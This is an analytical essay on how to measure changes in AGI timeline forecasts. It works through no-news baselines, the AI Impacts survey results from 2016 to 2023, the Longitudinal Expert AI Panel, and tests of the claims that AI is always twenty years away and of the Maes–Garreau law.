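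Davidson mainly objects that Laplace's rule starts with far too high a chance of success. It implies that researchers in 1956 had a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance within ten years. These odds were clearly absurd from the outset, and most of the rule's updating on the decades of failure only corrects them. Davidson therefore lets the forecaster choose the chance of success in the first year, 1/N. In the version he prefers, the yearly chance after n failures is 1/(N + n).

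His central value for the first-year chance is 1 in 300, based on how long other ambitious research projects have taken. Sixty-four years of failure reduce it only to 1 in 364, whereas under Laplace's rule they reduce the yearly chance from 1 in 2 to 1 in 66. Those years are weak evidence against his forecast because it gave AGI only a small chance of arriving during them. With his value, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 4%, and the median wait, by the same algebra as before, is 363 years.

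Besides the count that gave 4%, Davidson counted trials by researchers' working years and by computing power, which gave 8% and 15%. He expected both to grow quickly, so that each coming year would contain more trials. His overall estimate, which also allowed for the possibility that AGI will never arrive, was 8% by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%. The report calls this estimate a prior, a probability from before the evidence comes in. Coefficient Giving's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a later copy of the report, notes that it is technically also a posterior, since it already takes account of the failure to build AGI by the end of 2020. It is therefore close to a no-news forecast for someone who had started thinking about AGI in 1956.

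### The net update

In symbols,

net update = D₂ − m

A negative result means that what the forecaster learned led them to expect AGI sooner, and a positive result means that it led them to expect AGI later. The result is the same whether the forecasts are expressed as dates or as years remaining, because converting to years remaining subtracts the same statement date from both D₂ and m, which leaves their difference unchanged. The net update therefore avoids the disagreement between the two measures, but calculating it requires knowing the shape of the earlier forecast.

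Chloe's net update in moving from 2045 to 2050 depends on the shape of her earlier forecast. If she was nearly certain of 2045, her net update is five years later. If her forecast was uniform, the net update is zero. With a constant hazard rate it is five years earlier, and with the heavy tail it is ten years earlier.

Anna kept her date at 2045 for ten years. Unless she was nearly certain of that date from the start, she must have seen evidence that AGI would come sooner than she had thought, because each year without AGI should have moved her date later. With a constant hazard rate, the passage of ten years alone would have moved it to 2055, so her net update is ten years earlier.

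If a forecaster's median date moves earlier, as Dmitri's did, the net update is negative whatever the shape of the distribution, because time alone can't move the median earlier. If the median moves later, even by a lot, the direction of the net update is unclear without more information, because time alone can move the median later by any amount if the distribution has a heavy enough tail or a gap.

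The method also works for probabilities. In the earlier example, a forecaster in 2026 gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2040. By 2033 half of the 14 years will have passed. If the forecaster had spread the 40% evenly over those years, the remaining 20% is a quarter of the 80% not yet ruled out, so the no-news forecast is 25%. For a constant hazard rate, *Updating on the passage of time and conditional prediction* gives a formula that needs only the original figure. The chance of no AGI was 60% over 14 years, so over seven years it is the square root of 0.6, or 77%, which leaves a 23% chance of AGI. A forecaster who says 35% in 2033 has lowered the published figure by five points but made a net upward update of ten to twelve points.

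### Why the date can drift when the average probability can't

A date that predictably moves later seems to break a rule of probability theory. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, a blog post that gave the rule this name, states that the average probability a person expects to hold after seeing some evidence must equal the probability they hold now. For a hypothesis H and a piece of evidence E that may or may not turn up,

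P(H) = P(H|E) × P(E) + P(H|not E) × P(not E)

Here P(H|E) is the probability of H after observing E. Anyone who expects evidence to raise their probability on average should have raised it already.

Let H be "AGI by 2045" and take the uniform forecast from 2015, which gives it 50%. There is a one-in-six chance that AGI arrives by 2025, in which case the probability of H becomes 100%. Otherwise it falls to 40%, because only 20 of the remaining 50 years come before 2045. The average is

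1/6 × 100% + 5/6 × 40% = 50%

The rule holds even though the probability will fall in five cases out of six, because the large rise in the sixth case balances the small falls in the other five.

The dates balance too. In the five cases without AGI by 2025, the median moves to 2050. In the sixth case, AGI has arrived between 2015 and 2025, on average in 2020. The average of all six dates is 2045. This balance is exact because the forecast's median and average are the same date, but medians do not balance exactly in general. People keep publishing AGI forecasts only if AGI has not arrived, so a series of published medians includes the later dates, such as 2050, without the earlier dates, such as 2020, that would offset them.

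Lewis (2023), in *Rational predictions often update predictably*, argues that a rational forecast can drift in a predictable direction, as long as the average of its possible future values, weighted by their probabilities, equals its current value. Some forecasters have treated any such drift as a mistake, and Lewis quotes Yudkowsky mocking people who update slowly in directions that others can foresee. The effect is not limited to questions with a deadline. In Lewis's example, a forecaster gives Emmanuel Macron a 60% chance of winning an election. The next piece of news will probably be good for the favorite and raise this to 63%, but bad news would be more surprising and lower it to 54%. The average stays at 60% if good news is twice as likely as bad news.

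Lewis extends this argument to forecasts of dates. New evidence will usually pull a lopsided forecast toward its most likely outcome and occasionally push it far into the tail. Apart from the effect of waiting, an AGI forecast with a long tail of late dates should therefore often move slightly earlier and occasionally move much later. This makes a run of small negative net updates weak evidence that the forecaster is biased or slow. Showing that would take a track record over many questions.

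*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) uses the rule to test whether people change their minds too much. It measures movement as the sum of the squared changes in probability, and uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a forecaster who updates correctly, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. In the uniform example, the squared change is 0.25 if AGI arrives and 0.01 if it doesn't, so expected movement is 0.05. Uncertainty starts at 0.25 and ends at either 0 or 0.24, with an expected value of 0.20, so its expected fall is also 0.05.

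Augenblick and Rabin ran the test on more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, their probabilities moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified. The test doesn't work on someone who reports only an expected value, such as an expected inflation rate, because any sequence of expected values could come from a rational person who was uncertain enough about the outcome. Likewise, large swings in a forecaster's median AGI date don't show overreaction unless the forecaster also reported how uncertain they were.

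### What the calculation requires

The formulas assume that F is known, but forecasters rarely publish a whole distribution. Calculating the no-news median requires only the chance the old forecast gave to the period that has passed and the date at a certain percentile above its median. Published dates for 10%, 50% and 90% are enough for a rough estimate, and the same approach works for survey medians. The longer the wait, the higher the percentile needed. When the old forecast's 80% date arrives, the new median is the old forecast's 90% date, which the forecaster probably guessed.

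*Updating on the passage of time and conditional prediction* proposes that forecasters supply a curve showing how their probability should change if nothing but time passes, though it says this may be too much to ask. The post suggests that a constant hazard rate might often be good enough. In its example of how long Vladimir Putin would stay in power, a detailed model of mortality and coups gave almost the same curve as a constant rate. But that question had a deadline eight years away. For AGI forecasts that run for decades, the shapes in the table above give medians up to 15 years apart after ten years without news.

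The chance that AGI never arrives causes more trouble. Suppose a forecaster in 2015 gave 20% to "never" and spread the other 80% evenly from 2015 to 2063, which makes the median 2045. Every year without AGI raises the share for "never". By 2051 it reaches 50%, and after that the forecaster has no median date. Two people can assign the same probabilities to every date up to the median and still have very different no-news forecasts, because only one of them thinks AGI may never arrive.

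Another difficulty is that forecasters usually learn more over time than just the fact that AGI has not arrived. Davidson describes his estimate as suitable for someone who went into isolation in 1956 and each year heard only how much effort had gone into AI and that AGI had not been built. Among other things, the estimate leaves out evidence of how close AI is to AGI and how fast it is getting there, which some people consider the most important evidence. He thought his framework's near-term probabilities were too high because the AI systems of 2021 were far less capable than AGI.

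The net update includes the effect of all that evidence, along with any change in the forecaster's reasoning or definition of AGI. It also includes the effect of seeing no progress, because the no-news forecast assumes the forecaster learned only that AGI had not arrived in those ten years. A forecaster who expected warning signs well before AGI and saw none should move their date later than the no-news median.

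## Measuring the change between two surveys

The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved two years earlier in the six years between the 2016 and 2022 AI Impacts surveys. The net update depends on the no-news median, which is where the 2016 forecast's median would fall in 2022 if the only new information were that HLMI had not yet arrived.

The 2016 survey went to everyone who had published at two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS (then called NIPS) and ICML, in 2015. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports that 352 of 1,634 people replied between 3 May and 28 June. In summer 2022, AI Impacts put almost identical questions to about 4,271 authors from the same two conferences, and 738 replied. Most questions went to a random subset of respondents, so the HLMI forecast is based on answers from 259 people in 2016 and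 461 in 2022.

Each respondent gave three points, such as the number of years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of the event. The analysts fitted a gamma distribution, which has two adjustable parameters, to each person's points by minimizing the squared errors. They then averaged everyone's curves year by year. The combined forecast is the date at which this average reaches 50%, which in 2016 was 45 years away.

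### Four baselines for the same six years

The four shapes of forecast from the previous section give four no-news medians.

| Shape of the 2016 forecast | No-news median in 2022 | Net update, given 2059 |
|---|---|---|
| Near-certainty about 2061 | 2061 | −2 years |
| Uniform, 2016 to 2106 | 2064 | −5 years |
| Constant hazard rate | 2067 | −8 years |
| Heavy tail, counted from 1956 | 2071.5 | −12.5 years |

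In the last row, the median wait in 2016 was 45 years, three quarters of the field's age of 60. The field was 66 in 2022, so the same ratio gives a wait of 49.5 years.

All four net updates are negative, but the largest is six times the smallest. The two published descriptions of this change also turn out to be net updates under different baselines. "About eight years shorter" is right if researchers' forecasts had a constant hazard rate, and "only one year earlier" is right if they were nearly certain of their date. (The second figure uses the corrected 2060, which takes a year off every number in the last column.)

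The 2016 answers were clearly not nearly certain, so we can rule out the first row. We need the curve to choose among the other rows.

### Estimating the baseline from the 2016 curve

For the combined forecast of 2016, Grace and colleagues give two points, 10% within nine years and 50% within 45. The rest is interpolation.

Start with straight lines. If the curve climbs steadily to 10% over nine years, then after six years it has reached

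F = 10% × 6/9 = 6.7%

The no-news median is the year when the old curve reaches (1 + 0.067)/2, or 53.3%. Between the two published points, the curve rises 40 percentage points in 36 years, about 1.1 points per year. At that rate, going from 50% to 53.3% takes three years, so the no-news median is 2064 and the net update is −5 years.

This is probably a little too small, because the true curve should already be flattening at the median. These averages are lopsided. On the 2023 survey's curve, Adamczewski marks the 20% date as 2031, the median as 2047 and the 80% date as 2110, so the 80% date is 63 years after the median and the 20% date only 16 years before it.

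A lognormal distribution, which is a bell curve in the logarithm of the waiting time, has this kind of tail. One fitted to the 10% and 50% dates from 2023 puts the 80% date at about 2101, fairly close to 2110. One fitted to the same two points from 2016 gives HLMI a 5.4% chance of arriving in the first six years. The no-news median is then the old 52.7% date, which is 49 years after the survey, or 2065. The net update is therefore −6 years, or −5.6 years using a Weibull curve through the same two 2016 points.

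The combined forecast was about five or six years earlier than the passage of time alone would have put it, or four or five years earlier with the corrected date. This result is closest to the table's uniform row and is between the two published descriptions.

The same method gives a different answer for the 10% date. Grace and colleagues list that date as 2025 in the 2016 survey and 2029 in the 2022 survey. The date moved four years later while the distance to it fell from nine years to seven, as in Chloe's case. The no-news date is when the old forecast reaches 14.9%, which is the 5.4% that had expired by 2022 plus a tenth of the remaining 94.6%. The lognormal curve reaches that total in 2028, and the Weibull curve reaches it between 2029 and 2030. The published date of 2029 falls between these, so the net update at the 10% point is about zero. The middle of the researchers' forecast for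 HLMI had moved earlier by 2022, but they did not think HLMI was more likely in the next few years than before.

### A crowd is not one forecaster

The problem with this estimate is that the no-news formula describes one person revising one curve, whereas the combined forecast averages the forecasts of hundreds of people.

Suppose every respondent expects a constant hazard rate, with a median wait of 10 years for half of them and 100 years for the other half. The median of the averaged curve is 26 years. Six years pass without HLMI, and nobody learns anything else. Because each respondent's hazard rate is constant, everyone gives the same distribution of years remaining as before, so a second survey again finds a median of 26 years. But applying the formula to the averaged curve gives 35 years.

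The formula counts the six years without the event as evidence against the first group and shifts weight to the second. But a survey counts every respondent equally, including those whose early predictions have proved wrong.

A repeated survey should therefore drift less than the formula implies, but it can't drift backward, since each person's no-news median can only stay the same or move later. The true no-news median for 2022 is thus between 2061 and 2065, so the net update is 2 to 6 years earlier. At the 10% point, the same correction makes the net update larger instead of smaller, putting it between 0 and 4 years later.

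The typical respondent's answers suggest that the drift could be small. AI Impacts reports median answers of 15 years for a 10% chance of HLMI and 40 years for a 50% chance. A Weibull curve through those two points gives HLMI less than a 2% chance of arriving in the first six years, and if it doesn't arrive by then, the median date moves only half a year later. Much of the early probability in the combined forecast must have come from a minority with short timelines. Anyone with the individual 2016 responses could determine the size of the drift by updating each person's curve separately and then averaging.

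### If the date always recedes

The writer Gwern Branwen also reached eight years, with a different argument, in a comment on Grace's 2022 post. Branwen described the so-called Maes–Garreau law as the claim that people always predict AGI will come a safe distance after their own retirement. If the law held, a new group of researchers at the same career stage, surveyed six years later, should have said 2067, but they said 2059. Anyone who believes the law must therefore count the change as eight years, not two.

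Branwen wondered whether the shift was a one-time shock from the recent success of larger models. If it repeated with every survey, the number of years remaining would reach zero around 2050, because 45 years, falling by eight every six years, would reach zero in just under 34 years.

Branwen does not believe the law and thinks its supporters picked a few convenient examples. The comment was meant to annoy people who informally believe the law by showing them what it implies. Another commenter pointed out that in the 2022 data, researchers' years in the field had almost no relation to their timelines. More experienced researchers gave slightly longer timelines, whereas a law about retirement would predict shorter ones.

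The retirement law and a constant hazard rate both give 2067, but under the law the forecast date moves later because of a bias, whereas under a constant hazard rate a sensible forecaster is right to move it later as time passes without AI arriving. A reader who rejects the law, as Branwen does, still has to choose a baseline, and the argument gives no reason to choose 2061.

### Other reasons the date could have moved

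A combined forecast can change by a few years without anyone changing their mind, because different people answered each survey. In 2016, the combined forecast was 30 years among respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia and 74 years among those who had been undergraduates in North America. If the combined forecast behaved like a simple average, moving five percent of the sample from the North American group to the Asian group would shorten it by about two years, which is as much as the forecast date changed between 2016 and 2022.

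Asking the same people again avoids this. *Forecasting AI Progress* reports a 2019 survey of people who had also answered in 2016. Their combined forecast moved 14 years later, from 2062 to 2076, and the distance grew from 46 years to 57. The forecast became later under all four baselines, the opposite of the change between 2016 and 2022. However, AI Impacts warns that the 2019 survey reworded many questions, including the definition of HLMI, so part of the shift may come from the wording.

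Some respondents in both surveys gave dates for the full automation of labor, when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. In principle, their answers should be close to those for HLMI, because a machine that can do every task can do every job, but the combined forecast was 2138 in 2016 and 2164 in 2022. The date moved 26 years later and the number of years remaining grew by 20. Even against the heavy-tailed baseline, the net update is eight years later. Only 97 people answered this question in 2016 and 202 in 2022, so the results are less reliable than those for HLMI. Still, this question alone would suggest that researchers had become much more skeptical.

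Readers mostly don't see both forecasts. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cite the 2023 survey and found seven that quoted its forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) or for full automation of labor. Six gave only the HLMI forecast, and one gave both.

Adamczewski also checked how much the combined forecast depends on the way analysts process the answers. A gamma curve has two adjustable numbers and each respondent gave three points, so the curve usually misses at least one. A bad fit tends to match two points and ignore the third, which is always the 10% or the 90% point. In one example, a respondent gave an event a 90% chance of happening within 150 years and the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. More than 15% of the fits were extremely poor. Poor fits could distort a no-news forecast, because the chance of arrival in the first few years depends on the low end of the curve.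 But when Adamczewski refitted the 2023 answers with curves that pass through all three points, the average hardly changed.

The way the curves are combined matters much more. Taking the median respondent's probability for each year, rather than the mean as the original analysts did, gives a narrower forecast, with less probability in the early years and the far tail. Adamczewski uses the median, though with very little confidence that it is better, and pools the HLMI answers with those on the full automation of labor. This gives 20%, 50% and 80% dates of 2048, 2073 and 2103, compared with 2031, 2047 and 2110 for HLMI alone under the original method. The 50% date moves 26 years later even though no researcher's answers changed.

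An analyst who processes both surveys in the same way can still compare them. But these problems are a good reason to follow Adamczewski's advice and quote two dates, such as the 20% and 80% dates, instead of a single median. Between 2016 and 2022, the 10% and 50% dates moved in opposite directions, which a single median can't show.

### From 2022 to 2023

The next survey, in October 2023, found a much larger change in much less time. The HLMI date moved from 2060 to 2047, and the two surveys were 14 months apart, according to the journal version of the paper by Grace and colleagues. The number of replies grew to 2,778, including 1,714 to the HLMI question.

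The sample had changed too, since AI Impacts now wrote to authors from six publication venues, up from two. But the respondents from NeurIPS and ICML, 58% of the total, gave answers very similar to those of the whole group. The combined forecast also fell by 12 years under both wordings of the question. It went from 29 years in 2022 to 17 in 2023 among people asked for a number of years, and from 46 to 34 among people asked for probabilities. Grace and colleagues ran a significance test on the first group and found that chance would rarely produce such a large difference (p = 0.0001). They tested the time until HLMI, so about a year of the 12-year drop is time that passed between the surveys.

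The table compares this change with the earlier ones. Elapsed time is in whole calendar years, and the last column gives the net update from the near-certain baseline to the heavy-tailed one.

| Forecast | Change in date | Years elapsed | Change in years remaining | Net update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 2016 → 2022 | −2 | 6 | −8 | −2 to −12.5 |
| HLMI, same people, 2016 → 2019 | +14 | 3 | +11 | +14 to +9 |
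| Full automation of labor, 2016 → 2022 | +26 | 6 | +20 | +26 to +8 |
| HLMI, 2022 → 2023 | −13 | 1 | −14 | −13 to −14.6 |
| Full automation of labor, 2022 → 2023 | −48 | 1 | −49 | −48 to −51 |

For the 2023 survey, the choice of measure or baseline makes little difference. Researchers expected HLMI at least 13 years sooner than in the previous survey, and nearly all of that change reflected new information rather than the passage of time. ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out between the two surveys.

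Dividing the time between surveys by the change in the forecast date shows how much the choice of baseline matters. For HLMI from 2016 to 2022, the ratio is three, so the size of the update depends almost entirely on the baseline. From 2022 to 2023, the ratio is less than a tenth, so the baseline can be ignored. When the ratio is near or above one, an analyst who gives a single number should also state the baseline.

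Changes in date and in years remaining can differ substantially even when the gap between surveys is short. The 2022 and 2023 surveys also asked about 32 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry and writing a high-school essay. On average, the 50% dates for these tasks moved 1.0 year earlier. The gap between the surveys was about 1.2 times that change, so the average task came about 2.2 years closer when measured by years remaining.

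Near-term tasks also show how misleading dates can be when surveys are further apart. Grace and colleagues compared 18 tasks with their 2016 forecasts and found that 15 had moved later and three earlier. The 2016 respondents had expected many of these tasks within ten years, and dates that close move later quickly as years pass without success. For example, they expected AI to translate as well as a fluent amateur by 2024, eight years away. Seven years without success would move that date to 2027 or 2028 with a uniform forecast, and to 2031 with a constant hazard rate. So we'd expect later dates for such tasks even from people who hadn't changed their views, so long as they thought AI still couldn't do the tasks.

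### After 2023

AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024. In *FAQ*, an October 2025 post on the survey's methods, Grace (2025) described the results as "coming soon", but the group's blog still had none in January 2026. Whenever they appear, the years remaining should be counted from 2024. With only one year elapsed, the no-news median for comparison is between 2047 and about 2048.4 across the four baselines. An HLMI date before 2047 would mean that researchers had again shifted toward expecting HLMI sooner, and a date of 2049 or later would mean they had shifted back.

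Newer figures come from a different group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. It regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and others, along with superforecasters, who have strong records in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

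In the panel's forecasts, AGI means a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The panelists first estimated the chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. The median expert said 80%. The panelists then estimated the year in which this agreement will come, assuming it comes before 2100. The experts' median was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters also said 80%, and their median year was 2047.

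These are calendar dates, but 2050 is not a median in the sense of this report's D, because it assumes that the panel agrees by 2100 and leaves out the 20% chance that it does not. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%. That is halfway between the 50% and 75% points, so linear interpolation gives 2057 or 2058. This estimate is rough because it combines medians from two separate questions, but it is seven or eight years later than the headline date.

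The researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a date of 2047, and the panel's experts in 2026 gave 2050, both 24 years away. This match doesn't show whether anyone's timeline receded, because the panel had different members, used a definition that left out physical work, and gave a date that counted only if AGI came before 2100.

Measuring change requires asking the same question twice, which the panel did for the first time in Wave 8. The question was where AI's impact by 2040 would fall on the Technological Richter Scale, devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. On this scale, a 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, an 8 is one of the century, such as electricity, and a 9 is one of the millennium, such as agriculture. The first answers came in the summer of 2025 and the second nine months later.

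| Group | Mean expected level, 2025 | Mean expected level, 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

These averages come from people who answered both times, including 264 experts and superforecasters, so a change in the sample can't explain the rise. About 74% of people stayed within one point of their first forecast, while 15% raised theirs and 11% lowered theirs by more than a point. The share of experts who thought "technology of the century" was the most likely outcome grew from 38% to 53%.

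This is a fixed-event forecast. The target stayed at 2040, so the window shrank from about 15 years to a little over 14. Without any news, the chance of a very large impact by 2040 should have fallen slightly, because nine months had passed without one. For example, a 30% chance spread evenly over 15 years would fall to about 29%. The panel's expectations rose anyway, so the net update is slightly larger than the published change. If the question had been about AI's impact "in 15 years", the target would have moved to about 2041 in the second wave, and the answers could have risen just because AI had longer to develop.

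Nine months is short compared with 15 years, so the correction is small this time. It will grow if the panel keeps asking about 2040. By 2033 about half the original window will have passed, so an unchanged forecast will be a substantial upward update.

Some of the panel's other forecasts became outdated sooner. The experts' median forecast was that, by the end of 2026, the longest software task an AI could complete with 80% reliability would be one that takes a skilled person 3.4 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR posted a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That figure was available to panelists who answered in the last three days but not to those who answered in April, although both groups have the same statement date in the results.

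## Testing the claim that AI is always twenty years away

A comparison of two surveys covers only the years between them, but a popular saying holds that human-level AI has been twenty years away for as long as anyone has made forecasts. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) put the saying in testable form. He wrote that people in the 1940s often expected machines with general intelligence in about twenty years, and that the date has since been "receding at a rate of one year per year". Müller and Bostrom likewise remarked that predictions cluster around 25 years ahead "no matter at what point in time one asks". The saying is still in use. *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026), an economist's blog post from October 2026, is subtitled "Like fusion power, superhuman AI is 20 years away".

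Bostrom suggests that forecasters might settle on two decades because it is soon enough to attract attention but far enough away to allow for breakthroughs that nobody can yet describe. A shorter forecast is easier to doubt, because most technologies that will matter in five or ten years are already in limited use. Twenty years may also be about the length of a typical forecaster's remaining career, which limits the risk to their reputation. Armstrong and Sotala report the same suspicion, that forecasters get credit for working on something important while nobody can prove them wrong during their careers.

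All of this explains a habit, so it makes sense to check first that the habit exists.

### Turning the saying into a slope

The saying combines two claims, that forecasters put AI about twenty years away and that the number of years they forecast stays the same as time passes. Either can be true without the other. For example, if half the forecasters in every decade said AI was five years away and the other half said sixty, the average forecast date would move one year later each year, even though nobody said twenty.

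To test whether the length stays the same, plot each forecast's arrival date D against its statement date s and fit a straight line by least squares:

D = a + b × s

The slope b is the number of years by which the forecast date moves later per calendar year. A slope of 0 means that forecasters keep predicting the same date, as Anna did, and a slope of 1 means that they keep predicting the same number of years remaining, as Boris did. If the slope is above 1, the number of years remaining grows.

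Now fit a line to years remaining instead. Since R = D − s, subtracting s from both sides gives

R = a + (b − 1) × s

This is the least-squares line for R because each point has shifted by the same amount as the line directly above or below it, leaving the errors unchanged. The slope is therefore exactly 1 lower, whatever the data.

The same forecasts can show a much stronger trend when measured by predicted date than by years remaining. Suppose forecasters in 1970, 1990 and 2010 predict AI by 1990, 2015 and 2030, respectively. The years remaining are 20, 25 and 20. Their slope against the statement date is 0, and the statement date explains none of their variation. The predicted dates have a slope of 1, and the statement date explains 98% of their variation.

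Significance tests have the same problem, because statistical software normally tests whether a slope differs from zero. When forecasts are measured in years remaining, a slope of zero means that AI stays the same number of years away, as the saying claims, so a "not significant" result means that the data are compatible with the saying. When forecasts are measured by date, the same result means that the data are compatible with forecasters holding a fixed date.

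Over a long enough period, a slope near 0 is impossible if AI has not arrived. Someone in 1950 who expected AI in twenty years named 1970, while anyone forecasting in 2014 had to name a year after 2014. The predicted date therefore had to move at least 44 years later over those 64 years, a slope of about 0.7, whatever people thought of AI's prospects. Today's dates being much later than those of the 1950s is thus very weak evidence that AI is always twenty years away. Supporting that claim requires a slope near 1 rather than 0.7, which is much harder to establish.

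### What the old predictions show

AI Impacts ran a similar test on its cleaned list of 65 public predictions. The correlation between the date of a prediction and the years remaining was 0.13, on a scale where 0 means no straight-line relation and 1 means a perfect one. The prediction date explains less than 2% of the variation in years remaining. With 65 predictions, chance alone would produce a correlation at least this strong about three times in ten. The data are compatible with the claim that the number of years remaining stays constant.

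They are a weak test of the claim, however, since most of the predictions were made within twenty years of one another. AI Impacts also compared predictions from before and after 2000, and found that both groups expected AI in a similar number of years. The share of people expecting AI within any given number of years differed between the groups by at most about 15 percentage points, which could easily be chance. But the predicted dates were quite different, with a median of 2024 for the earlier predictions and 2042 for the later ones.

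The oldest predictions don't fit the pattern. All six made before 1980 gave less than the overall median of 30 years. If they came from the same distribution as the rest, each would have had a 50% chance of falling below the median, and the probability of all six doing so would be 1.6%. The first forecasters were apparently more optimistic than later ones, in which case the predicted date at first moved later by more than a year per year.

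But six public statements are a small sample, and a larger one from the same period supports the opposite conclusion. In a 1972 poll that the AI researcher Donald Michie later reported, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence estimated how many years computers would take to show intelligence at an adult human level.

| Answer | Respondents |
|---|---|
| 5 years | 0 |
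| 10 years | 1 |
| 20 years | 17 |
| 50 years | 19 |
| More than 50 years | 25 |

Müller and Bostrom print these figures as percentages, but they add up to 62, so they are almost certainly numbers of people. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* describes the respondents as roughly divided among 20 years, 50 years and more than 50 years, which is consistent with that reading. The median answer was 50 years, or 2022. AI Impacts compared this survey with ten others, all from 2005 or later, and only two of them had a longer median.

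*Michie and overoptimism* (Grace, 2015) concludes that AI researchers did not simply say "twenty years" every year after the Dartmouth workshop of 1956. It also points out that the poll offered no option between 20 and 50 years, so people who would have said 35 may have rounded up. If the views of the 19 people who chose 50 were spread evenly between 20 and 50 years, the median would be about 41 years, or 2013, which is still about twice the twenty years in the saying.

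The poll also allows a rough estimate of the slope over four decades. Müller and Bostrom's median, from 2012 and 2013, was 2040, which is 18 years later than Michie's 2022. The two were about 40 years apart, so the slope is 0.45. Starting from 2013 instead of 2022 raises it to about 0.7. Using AI Impacts' 2016 survey as the later one, with its date of 2061, gives a slope of 0.9 from 2022 or 1.1 from 2013. These surveys asked different people different questions, and the choice of survey affects the slope more than anything else in the calculation.

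It is fair to say that up to the 2010s, the predicted arrival date of AI moved back by roughly a year per year, though the surveys would also fit a much slower rate. The claim that forecasts typically placed AI twenty years away is harder to defend.

### A preference for sixteen to twenty-five years

Armstrong and Sotala found that 21 of 62 expert predictions (34%) and 13 of 33 non-expert predictions (39%) put AI 16 to 25 years away. They took this as weak evidence that experts prefer that range, though nearly two thirds of all the predictions fell outside it.

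Armstrong and Sotala were more struck that expert and non-expert predictions looked almost the same, which suggested that experts knew nothing useful that other people didn't. This finding came from a spreadsheet error. AI Impacts explains that one column recorded how each person had arrived at a prediction. One of its eight possible entries, "expert authority", meant roughly that the prediction rested on an expert's judgment without further argument. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently read that entry as marking the experts themselves. As a result, five people, including the roboticist Rodney Brooks and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala both agree that this was a mistake. The combined figure of 34 predictions out of 95 doesn't depend on the label, so the error doesn't affect it.

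Armstrong then counted again, using AI Impacts' grouping of the forecasters by field and a slightly wider range.

| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

He warned that the data were extremely sparse, but AGI researchers, who work directly on general intelligence, were twice as likely as other AI researchers to choose a date 10 to 25 years away.

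That could be the sweet spot Bostrom describes. It could also come from who enters the field. AI Impacts' *AI Timelines* argues that experts probably underestimate the time to human-level AI because optimists are more likely to become experts, and that this bias is stronger among AGI researchers and may amount to decades. A similar selection affects who makes public predictions. When AI Impacts compared public predictions with surveys of similar people, the survey dates were roughly a decade later. If the people who join the field and talk to reporters are those who think AI is about twenty years away, public predictions will be about twenty years in every decade, even if nobody chooses that number because it is safe.

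### The Maes–Garreau law

A rival explanation is that forecasters choose dates near the end of their expected lifetimes. In a 1993 talk, Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab described a survey of people who had publicly predicted that humans would upload their minds to computers. She had plotted their predicted dates against the years in which they would turn seventy, and according to Rodney Brooks, the two matched for everyone surveyed. Maes didn't keep the data. Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired*, stated the idea as a law and named it after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau, who had noticed that people writing about other technologies also hoped to live to see them.

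*The Maes-Garreau Point*, Kelly's original statement of the law in The Technium, says that most favorable predictions about future technology fall within the lifetime of the person making them. In the version Gwern Branwen used, AGI instead always comes safely after the forecaster's retirement. Kelly collected predictions himself and found that in half of them, the forecaster would live to see the Singularity (roughly, the point at which superhuman AI transforms everything) if they reached the age of 100. Even with that generous assumption about lifespan, half falls short of the "most" in Kelly's law.

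Armstrong and Sotala tested a more specific version of the claim, that people predict AI will arrive around the end of their own lives. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy in 55 cases, and only 12 of those predicted dates (22%) fell within five years of the expected death. AI Impacts instead correlated forecasters' ages with the number of years until their predicted date for AI. If everyone named the year of their own death, each additional year of age would shorten the forecast by a year, and the correlation would be strongly negative. It was −0.017, practically zero.

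AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* suggests why Maes might still have seen the pattern. The supposed motive is a wish to escape death, which uploading would satisfy directly but human-level AI would not. The law may therefore hold for uploading but not for AI, although nobody can check the uploading claim because Maes's data is lost.

### Why failed predictions look like all the others

Armstrong and Sotala also argued that recent predictions probably contain the same errors as the failed ones. Of the 95 predictions, 15 had already failed, and a chart of how many years away AI was in those 15 predictions resembled the chart for the whole set.

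AI Impacts showed that this doesn't follow, using an invented case in which forecasters always divide their predictions equally among 10, 20 and 30 years. In each of 1980, 1990 and 2000, three forecasters make predictions, one for each distance. If AI still hasn't arrived by the end of 2010, all three predictions from 1980 have failed, compared with two from 1990 (the 10-year and 20-year predictions) and one from 2000 (the 10-year prediction).

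| Distance | Failed by 2010 | All predictions, 1980–2000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 3 | 3 |
| 20 years | 2 | 3 |
| 30 years | 1 | 3 |

The predictions that have already failed mostly gave AI a short time to arrive, because those deadlines pass sooner. So even if forecasters behaved the same way every decade, the failed predictions should give shorter times than the full set.

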